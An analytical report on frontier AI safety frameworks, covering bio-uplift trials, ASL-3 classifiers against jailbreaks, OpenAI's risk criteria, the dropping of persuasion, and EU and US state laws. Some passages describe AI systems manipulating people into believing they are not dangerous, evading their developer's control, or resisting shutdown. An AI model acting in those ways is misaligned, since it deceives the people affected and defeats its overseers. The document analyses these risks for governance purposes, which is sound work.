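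The two trials of novices, published in the same month, found an uplift factor of 4.16 for accuracy at a computer and 1.4 for success at a laboratory bench. The simplest explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires manual skill. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

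Quiz questions are also easier for a model to work with than a novice's questions, because an expert writes them in technical language and includes the facts that matter. A novice with a dish of dying cells has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give, even without any laboratory work.

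Hong and colleagues found signs of the same problem. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped. The models also gave bad advice on one of the harder tasks. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner, but were about as likely as the others to order the right ones. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident in the models, while people without it became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

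If the main obstacle is bad advice, a better model removes it, but if it is manual skill, a better chatbot may change little until machines do the manual work, which they have begun to do. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that major developers use, measures whether an AI agent can complete tasks that need both biology and software, and the leading models match or beat experts on it. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote a protocol for joining pieces of DNA, and a laboratory robot carried it out successfully. Trials in which people do the lab work by hand would not detect this route.

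The laboratory trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would need to find without attracting attention. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas the attacker in Anthropic's scenario has up to a year and is presumably more motivated.

### From showing danger to ruling it out

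For years a low score was enough to reassure developers, because a model that knew less about virology than virologists did probably could not turn a novice into one. A high score is much harder to interpret, because a model can answer test questions well and still be of little use in the laboratory. One of the laboratory trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), argued that benchmarks stopped being sufficient once models outscored experts on most of them. OpenAI's o3, for example, had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Laboratory trials could measure practical usefulness directly, but developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

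Anthropic's policy already required stronger protections both when a model has reached a threshold and when Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic released under the stronger ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic applied them because Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor on some proxies, and because some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less and kept the ordinary protections.

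ASL-3 brought in classifiers, separate models that read conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them mainly at "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. It did so because the attacker it had in mind would need help with a long series of steps, not just one fact. Anthropic also added more than 100 security measures against theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

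Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates it High for biology and chemistry but says the company had no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The agent scored above the average human on virology troubleshooting but below the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. Seven outside specialists thought it would especially help graduate students who already had laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

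OpenAI's main reason was that its previous models had been on the cusp of High, and it judged that the improvements since then, though each looked minor, could together push a model over the threshold. In a social media post that Fortune (2025) quoted, OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI later used almost the same wording when it rated GPT-5 High.

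The case for acting on such weak evidence is that leaving out necessary safeguards could be far more expensive than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million and the attack they might prevent would do $200 billion of damage, roughly the minimum for severe economic harm under OpenAI's definition. The safeguards would be worth the money if they had at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing the attack. A trial with 153 participants is too small to rule out a risk of that size.

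Under Anthropic's rule, an inconclusive result counts in favour of stronger safeguards. Reflection instead concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 offers novices material help, though it acknowledged that its trial of Beam had a small sample and a significant outlier. A small trial that finds no clear difference between two models cannot support that conclusion by itself, because both might help a great deal. Reflection used the trial as only one input to its assessment and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

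One weakness of the "cannot rule out" standard is that it's hard to say what would end the precaution. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It is hard to see what evidence could support that finding, because models have already passed the quizzes and the trials are too small to exclude a modest effect. For a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and treated the model as able to help with known weapons. The caution also inconveniences users, because classifiers sometimes block legitimate scientific questions.

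### Do the proxies measure the risk?

Ho and Berg studied eight developers' biological tests in June 2025 and concluded that the tests do not provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Four of the eight, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing about such tests. Among the others, automatically graded quizzes made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Some tests imitated the threat poorly. One asks a model to find errors inserted into published protocols, though an attacker could read the correct version.

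Trials with human participants were even rarer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with running one, although OpenAI had published its trial of GPT-4 in 2024.

Critics also object that the tests ignore manual skill and access to a laboratory, and that developers keep too much secret. Anthropic replies that some results are too sensitive to publish and that it shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. Ho and Berg accept part of this reply. But knowing the maximum score in the planning trial would not help a terrorist, and developers have an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities because finding them means extra work and delay.

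Anthropic largely concedes the point about manual skill. It describes written planning trials as much weaker proxies for real attacks, and says its estimates of real-world uplift depend on a probabilistic model. It also reports that some experts think people overstate the importance of hands-on experience. The laboratory trial gives those experts some support, because more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. The trial also supports the sceptics on the more complicated tasks, which nearly everyone failed.

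On laboratory access, the Frontier Model Forum agrees that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon. It therefore says companies should use the novice threshold mainly to decide whether to investigate further or add safeguards, and should base that decision on several kinds of evidence. I think this is the most defensible reading of the tests, and Ho and Berg reach a similar conclusion. They found the proxies weak but still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests had shown that the danger was plausible and nothing had ruled it out.

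Better evidence is affordable. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial's organiser proposes running one about every six months to check how informative the quizzes are, and considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. Trials of expert teams will be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score progress on a weapon that does not yet exist.

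## Who decides which scenarios are listed, and by what criteria?

Laboratory trials and attack-planning exercises take months of skilled work, so a company can test only a few scenarios this thoroughly. When OpenAI published its first list in 2023, it explained its choices in general terms. In April 2025 it set out five criteria, and a risk must meet all five to become a Tracked Category.

### The five criteria

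OpenAI credits part of the idea to Meta (2025), which had published four criteria of its own ten weeks earlier. The table compares the two lists.

| OpenAI's criterion | What it requires | Meta's version |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm | The same, plus at least one scenario along the pathway that Meta can simulate |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for the harm | None |
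| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Catastrophic": large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, with no figures |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of, for example, 2021 | The same, but compared with existing tools |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it | The same |

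OpenAI added the criterion "measurable", though Meta's requirement that it be able to simulate a scenario already partly covered this. Meta has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 document, leaves some potentially catastrophic outcomes off the main list until the company can measure them rigorously.

The plausibility criterion excludes fears nobody can explain. Without it, a company could never tell when it had prepared for enough threats. But it also excludes any harm whose steps nobody can yet describe. Mowshowitz thinks defending only against moves one can describe in detail is hopeless, especially when the adversary is an AI system acting on its own.

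Measurability matters because a threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But even an enormous risk can fail this criterion if it is hard to test. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its tracked list to its Research Categories in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. If OpenAI applied the criterion strictly, it might have to remove biology as well, since virology quizzes are a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory. OpenAI evidently accepts rough proxies for biology, and the proxies for an excluded risk may be no worse.

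The severity criterion is meant to reserve the strictest measures for the worst outcomes. OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so other harms, such as a loss of privacy or an unfair election, qualify only if they lead to one of those.

Under the "net new" criterion, a company does not have to answer for harms that people can already cause with a search engine. OpenAI's wording counts a harm as new even if AI only makes it much cheaper. Meta's criterion is narrower. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the existing tools in Meta's comparison include other companies' frontier models, so a risk could drop off Meta's list because a competitor had released a dangerous model first.

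The last criterion excludes harms that a company can correct. If a harm builds up slowly and is reversible, the company can watch how people use its model and fix the problem. A slow harm qualifies only if nobody could realistically stop or repair it.

A risk has to meet all five criteria, so one wrong judgement is enough to exclude it. Suppose a risk does meet all five, and OpenAI has a 90% chance of judging each criterion correctly. If the errors are independent, OpenAI will list the risk only 59% of the time. The Research Categories are supposed to cover some of the risks that are wrongly excluded.

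### Persuasion: on the list, then off it

Persuasion was one of the four categories on OpenAI's 2023 list. OpenAI (2023) reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce any content up to its capability level at almost no cost. A model rated low would be about as persuasive as a poor article, one rated medium would match a typical newspaper opinion piece, and one rated high would have the influence of a "country-wide change agent". A model rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and OpenAI thought it would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

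In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and did not make it a Research Category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the problem to other policies, including the Model Spec (OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing the risk of persuasion before release and rely on its terms of service and on monitoring after release.

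OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards and laws on labelling where content comes from. That is true, but it doesn't distinguish persuasion from biology and cybersecurity, which OpenAI still tracks. The company's framework also calls for better pandemic preparedness and better policies on cyberdefence.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit its criteria, but did not say which one it fails. The sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests the severity criterion. Mowshowitz concluded that only the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion could explain the decision. An anonymous safety researcher defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn partly because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, which suggests the measurability criterion.

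Persuasion easily meets two of the criteria. OpenAI itself described a plausible pathway to harm in 2023. The harm is also net new under OpenAI's wording, because anyone running a propaganda campaign in 2021 had to pay people to write and talk.

Whether persuasion meets the severity criterion depends on how persuasive the model is. If AI-written messages swung an election, the damage could be grave without causing deaths or financial losses. But a model at the old critical level would be a weapon for controlling nation-states, and it's hard to see how that could fail to meet the criterion when a large cyberattack can meet it.

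Journalists, platforms and governments can respond to ordinary propaganda, and chatbots may even help. Goldman and Kahn cite research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Mowshowitz accepts that it makes sense to leave out harms that people can deal with after they start, but he objects that very effective persuasion could prevent such a response, because the people it had convinced would not want to undo its effects. A model might even convince them that it was not dangerous.

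His scenario is speculative, but so is AI self-improvement, which OpenAI still tracks as a "potentially irremediable" risk whose consequences are hard to predict. OpenAI treated self-improvement as meeting the last criterion despite this uncertainty, and did not explain why it treated the most extreme form of persuasion differently.

The best reason for taking persuasion off the tracked list is probably that it is hard to measure. A test can show that a model changes opinions in a conversation, but not that it would change them across a country where other people are arguing back. However, OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for risks that it cannot yet measure rigorously, so this reason would justify moving persuasion there, as OpenAI did with nuclear weapons, rather than dropping it.

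Some critics objected on other grounds. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignores context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their models were approaching them. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was simply seeking revenue. He offered no evidence, and OpenAI's published reasoning doesn't settle the question.

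### Google adds manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category, Google DeepMind added a similar one. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company's new framework covered "harmful manipulation", meaning misusing a model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

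Google DeepMind lists version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, as its latest framework. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses a new model against the framework's capability levels. Version 3.1 covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for automated AI research and misalignment. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls this threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

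Google accepts some of the points that count against persuasion under OpenAI's criteria, writing that the harm would develop more slowly than other harms and that society could defend itself. But Google uses these points to decide how much protection to require, and concludes that they weigh against security measures that would substantially slow innovation. In practice this makes little difference, because Google recommends the same level of security against model theft for manipulation as for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

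Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier of thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe. This partly relaxes the severity requirement, but so far only for weapons and misalignment. A model that manipulated people on a moderate scale would still not reach any of Google's thresholds.

Google DeepMind has also begun to measure manipulation. In one study (Google DeepMind, 2026), researchers recorded participants' attitudes and then randomly assigned them to one of three groups: no AI, a model without explicit instructions to steer them, or a model with such instructions. They then measured attitudes again and observed what participants did. This design can show both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. It weakens the claim that nobody can test persuasion before release, but there is still a large gap between changing someone's mind in an experiment and causing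 severe harm, as there is between passing a virology quiz and making a weapon.

OpenAI has since covered harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document it wrote to meet legal requirements, but this did not restore persuasion to the Tracked Categories.

### Slow harm from companion chatbots

Companion chatbots provide conversation and emotional support, often for months or years. A user might become dependent on one, withdraw from friends and family, and in the worst cases come to serious harm. Neither OpenAI nor Google lists this scenario, and OpenAI's criteria help explain why.

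The scenario is plausible because each step is easy to describe. Whether it is severe depends on how the victims are counted. If 100 million people used such chatbots and one in 20,000 suffered a grave injury as a result, there would be 5,000 victims. That is enough to meet OpenAI's definition, which doesn't require all the injuries to come from one event. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold of 50 deaths but applies it to a single incident, so thousands of separate cases might not count.

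Measurement is harder. A developer could test in simulated conversations whether a model encourages dependence, but it would have to follow real users for longer than it usually has before a release to find out whether months of use make people worse off. It is also debatable whether the scenario is new. Companion apps existed in 2021, but they were much less fluent than today's models. OpenAI's wording is generous, so the greater scale alone might be enough for the scenario to count as new.

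The scenario fails most clearly on the last criterion, because the harm is slow and a company can change its model or limit how people use it. But a user's death can't be remedied, so the result depends on whether the criterion applies to each victim or to the harm across the whole population, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

The criterion also relies on somebody noticing the harm in time to act. A slow psychological harm may go unnoticed for years, even if it is easy to correct in principle, because there is no single disaster to investigate and many of the people affected will have had other troubles.

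A capability threshold may be the wrong tool for psychological harm. A model doesn't need expert knowledge to make someone dependent on it, and a mediocre model that flatters its users could do more damage than a more capable one that doesn't. Close monitoring after release seems more useful than testing ability before release. OpenAI writes that it studies its models' effects on emotional well-being outside its framework. The disadvantage is that the framework names no level of psychological harm at which OpenAI would have to withhold a model.

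### The industry's case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies already have ordinary policies for most risks, and that frameworks add a layer for the few those policies may not handle. It suggests that these few risks share four features: AI makes the danger greater than existing tools do, the harm would be severe and large in scale, there is a credible pathway to it, and it could be immediate or irreversible. These features are close to Meta's four criteria, and measurability is again not among them.

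The Forum reasons that a company may have to hold back a finished model or stop developing it, and cannot do that for every problem a chatbot might cause. Sorting risks by severity also lets the company focus on those that could do the most damage. Meta similarly warns against spreading effort across many theoretical risks that its technology may never present.

The Forum adds that governments generally recognise these dangers, whereas views of other AI risks may vary by culture. Shared recognition is useful in practice, because rules against biological weapons are easier to agree on than rules about political speech. But it doesn't show that the agreed risks are more likely or more harmful than the disputed ones.

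A short list is easiest to justify if a company's ordinary policies handle the unlisted risks well. A company that leaves a risk out of its framework is relying on those policies, usually without a published threshold at which it would have to stop. Prioritizing some risks is reasonable, but a short list alone doesn't show that anyone is managing the others.

The Forum sees a consensus forming around three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Each of its members covers at least two of them. Anthropic's 2024 policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic instead lists them among the capabilities it will investigate, reasoning that they could pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards are not yet clear.

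This reason is about what Anthropic knew, rather than how dangerous it thought cyberattacks were. Waiting for a better definition avoids setting a bad threshold, but OpenAI and Google had both set thresholds for cyberattacks by then. An imprecise threshold can still be useful. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. Because OpenAI had already set a threshold, it had to decide whether Astra might have reached it.

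### Looking for risks that nobody has named

Criteria can only sort risks that somebody has already proposed. In 2023 OpenAI had a workstream for finding other risks, which it called "unknown unknowns". The team that ran the framework was supposed to follow new research, watch for misuse and argue for adding new categories. It also had to report monthly on its work to OpenAI's leadership, its board and an internal advisory group.

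OpenAI dropped both the phrase and the workstream from its 2025 framework and didn't mention the removal in its list of changes. It still promises to review its Tracked Categories periodically, or when it learns significant new information, and to review the whole framework at least once a year.

Mowshowitz argues that unknown risks need their own category, even if the list is revised when new risks become known. Such a category lets a company be cautious about a powerful model before anyone can describe what might go wrong. He had already rated the unknown risks of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, as medium, the same as his rating for cybersecurity.

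OpenAI's 2023 framework did not go as far as he wanted. It had risk levels for its four named categories but not for unknown unknowns, so concern about unknown unknowns could not have stopped a release by itself. A rating like his would also have relied largely on intuition. OpenAI later dropped the standing duty to search for unknown unknowns. That change still matters, because somebody has to find a new danger before the company can learn significant new information about it.

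OpenAI isn't unusual in this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored most of the twelve companies near zero on their commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Meta does describe a method, which is to hold workshops with experts to think of new catastrophic outcomes and then design tests for any it finds. The Frontier Model Forum suggests studying how people use released models and consulting specialists in fields that the current list of risks doesn't cover.

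The Forum would then use its four features to decide whether a new risk belongs in a framework. A company could therefore search diligently, find a serious harm that builds up slowly, and still leave it out.

### Who approves the list

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, reviews and approves the threat models for the Tracked Categories and makes recommendations on proposed changes to the framework. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership also makes the final decision and can do so without consulting the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

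OpenAI's 2023 rules required anyone proposing a change to summarise the evidence for and against it. Someone at OpenAI should therefore have written such a summary for the proposal to drop persuasion as a category. The 2025 framework gives the public only a short explanation and doesn't repeat the requirement.

Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updating its framework, under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer. Google says only that "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review new versions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google also publishes no equivalent of OpenAI's five criteria, so it can more freely list a doubtful case such as manipulation, but outsiders are less able to challenge an omission.

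The executives who approve the list of scenarios also answer for the company's commercial results. This creates a conflict of interest, because each new category adds tests and may delay a release. Other high-risk industries use independent risk officers and auditors to limit this kind of pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

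The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, writes that companies should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable, and that the decision requires public debate. OpenAI, Google and Meta all provide for consulting outside experts, but none gives the experts a vote on which scenarios are listed.

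## What makes the listed categories persist?

Companies write their own lists of risks and can change them, but most have not. METR tabulated the threat models in twelve companies' policies in March 2025 and again that December. Nine of the twelve entries had not changed. OpenAI had dropped persuasion and reorganised its autonomy category, and Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation. METR also added cyber operations to Anthropic's entry, but Anthropic had already promised in 2024 to investigate them, so perhaps only METR's way of counting had changed. No company removed biological weapons or cyberattacks.

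A category may persist because the companies chose it well. That may be enough to explain the cyberattack category, since OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's Critical threshold in 2026. But a category can also persist because companies copy each other, have already paid for the tests and specialists, or want to compare new results with old ones, or because it is written into law.

### Copying

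The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations in the same field become more alike even when this doesn't make them more effective. They imitate each other when they are unsure what works, hire people with the same training, and yield to pressure from governments and others they depend on. Imitation is likely in frontier safety because nobody has yet shown which kind of framework prevents disasters.

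In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Meta for part of the five criteria and writes that its new Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, which set out the evidence about a model's abilities and protections, parallel Anthropic's policy. Both footnotes concern procedure, and neither shows OpenAI taking a category from a competitor. The criteria may even have led OpenAI to drop a category, since it cited them when it removed persuasion.

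METR's counts also show companies converging on procedure. METR looked for nine elements, such as conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policy, in twelve companies' policies. Out of a possible 108 appearances, it found 84 in March and 89 in December, and no element became rarer. However, METR took the nine elements from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its count can show that later companies resemble those three but would miss anything new that they added. Some of the likeness also comes from the companies' shared promise at Seoul to set thresholds.

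Imitation seems to explain how companies write their frameworks better than it explains which risks they include, since the risks vary more. In December, eleven of the twelve policies covered biological or chemical weapons and ten covered cyberattacks, but only six covered automated AI research. Cohere, whose framework focuses on risks to its business customers, lists malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination instead. The only companies with a category for persuasion or manipulation were Nvidia and OpenAI in March, and Nvidia and Google in December.

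### Tests and specialists

In *The Generic Biothreat* (2008), the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff describes how an imagined emergency can become a permanent part of government planning. American officials had no record of large biological attacks to learn from, so they acted out imagined ones. In a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter, former officials played the national leadership during a smallpox attack and ran short of vaccine. Planners used such exercises to find gaps in the country's defences, and the government then paid to fill them. Real events mattered too, especially the anthrax letters later that year. But preparations can keep their funding even if the imagined attack never happens, because a year without an attack doesn't show that they were unnecessary.

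A biology category in a safety framework persists for the same reasons. The absence of an attack can't show that the category is unnecessary, and the company has meanwhile hired virologists, acquired question sets and found outside partners. Running existing tests on the next model costs much less than building the first test for a different danger.

European rules add to this advantage. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. For each risk a company assesses, the Code calls for a testing team with knowledge of that risk. Suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or having designed a published and respected test for the risk. The Code also suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations and calls for independent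 outside evaluators with "significant domain expertise".

These standards are sensible, but a company can meet them more easily for biology than for a danger that has no specialists. The drafters saw this problem, so they accept equivalent experience from people in young fields. They also let a company proceed without outside evaluators if it has searched properly and found none, provided it accounts for the extra uncertainty.

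Companies have sometimes dropped a category despite the work they had already put into it. OpenAI had tracked persuasion for over a year when it dropped the category. Anthropic removed replication as a threshold but kept using tasks like those in its replication tests.

### Comparable results

A developer that replaces a test can't say whether its new model is more dangerous than its last one unless it runs the new test on both. Comparable results also save work under the Code, which lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it scores no higher than an earlier reference model on the relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full assessment. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.

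A company that meets these conditions doesn't need outside evaluators to test the new model for that risk. OpenAI also uses the exemption to decide when it can skip updating a model's safety report.

Suppose a company has five virology quizzes and then develops a sixth test that better predicts success in a laboratory. To keep the exemption, it would have to run the sixth test on the old reference model too, and it would lose the exemption if the new model did better. Keeping only the five quizzes is easier, but the Code limits this temptation by requiring benchmarks that are "at least state-of-the-art". The exemption probably matters more for small models and minor updates than for flagship models, because flagship models usually beat their predecessors.

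The need to compare results over time is a stronger reason to keep tests than to keep categories. In 2025 OpenAI replaced its four risk grades with two thresholds and split model autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, explaining that it measures self-improvement with different tests from the other two. OpenAI made these changes even though they left nothing to compare an old autonomy grade with.

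### The four European risks

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess "systemic" risks. It defines these broadly, as risks specific to the most advanced capabilities that could significantly affect the European market through their reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code picks out four "specified systemic risks", which companies must always assess, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains:

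- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks".
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

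The law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes that the Code's drafters "seesawed" over systemic risk and that early drafts also included infringements of fundamental rights. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the final Code's mention of democratic processes under the manipulation category but found the language too abstract to act on. It wanted the Code to name particular threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting.

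The Code separately requires companies to identify other systemic risks. They must list candidates, taking into account incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. The Code gives examples to draw on, including public mental health, privacy, discrimination, the environment, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images.

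Harm from companion chatbots would fit under public mental health. But a company has to treat it as a systemic risk only if it meets the AI Act's definition, which requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models. If a less advanced chatbot can make people just as dependent, the company could argue that the risk doesn't qualify.

A company also has little incentive to find a fifth risk. The four specified risks apply automatically, while any other applies only if the company identifies it. The company must then write scenarios for that risk, find qualified testers and define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A framework document on METR's website (2025) follows the Code's structure, listing the four specified risks as "primary" and providing for "any additional systemic risks specific to the model's capabilities". To save time, a company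 could cover only the four and report that it had found no others.

The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it can't easily ignore it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they have to show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations with fines since August 2026.

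### One definition in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They decide their own thresholds, but the thresholds must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the definition. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

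1. "Providing expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

The second item is narrower than the companies' own cyber categories. If a criminal directed a model through each step of an attack on a hospital network, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition because a person would be supervising the model. Yet help for human attackers is one of the main things companies test for. The definition doesn't mention manipulation or automated AI research either.

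California is stricter than some companies in one respect. It excludes harm from information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't a foundation model, a broad class that includes the models behind chatbots. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous advice, though it might be able to under Meta's 2025 criteria.

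New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has almost the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers had replaced much of the earlier text with California's. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same three items and the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage, so a stock market crash caused by a model might not qualify as a catastrophe. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later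 ones.

Illinois followed on 7 July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes as modelled substantially on the other two laws. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the three items and the figures. It also requires a yearly outside audit from 2028. The auditors check whether a company has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but they don't have to consider whether the list covers the right harms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them.

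The state laws also encourage copying. California's legislators wrote that major developers had already established frameworks as "an industry best practice", and then made them compulsory. All three laws require a company to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. DiMaggio and Powell treated imitation and government pressure as separate causes of similarity between organizations, but these laws require companies to keep following a practice that was already spreading by imitation.

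None of the three states requires frameworks to look for risks outside the definition, as the EU Code does.

### How the legal lists can change

| Document | Who reviews it | Does the review cover the list of risks? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, at least every two years | Yes |
| California SB 53 | The Department of Technology, yearly from 2027 | No, only which models and developers the law covers |
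| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services, yearly from 2028 | It can, because the office may recommend any update to the act |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state's emergency management agency, yearly from 2029 | It can, because the agency may recommend any update to the act |

Oddly, California requires an annual review of whether its law still covers the right companies, but not of whether it still covers the right harms. New York and Illinois did better, though a recommendation there doesn't change the definition until legislators amend the law. New York's office can also make rules, which may let it adjust how the law works in practice. If one state added manipulation to its definition, companies would face different definitions in different states, and that alone would give them a reason to oppose the change.

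The EU can change its list without passing a new law. A change in the "risk landscape" is one acceptable reason for an update, and the AI Office would then invite signatories to sign the new text. But signatories can withdraw at any time, and the first version took a year to produce, with over 1,400 participants and more than 1,600 written submissions.

The experts who led the drafting recommended regular updates, for example every two years, so that companies could plan ahead. In their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they would allow emergency updates "only in very rare and exceptional cases". Two years is a long time in this field, and autonomous replication took about that long to go from ARC's first tests to OpenAI's Research Categories. The drafters also warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to watch for developments at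 the frontier, and asked for a unit to do it.

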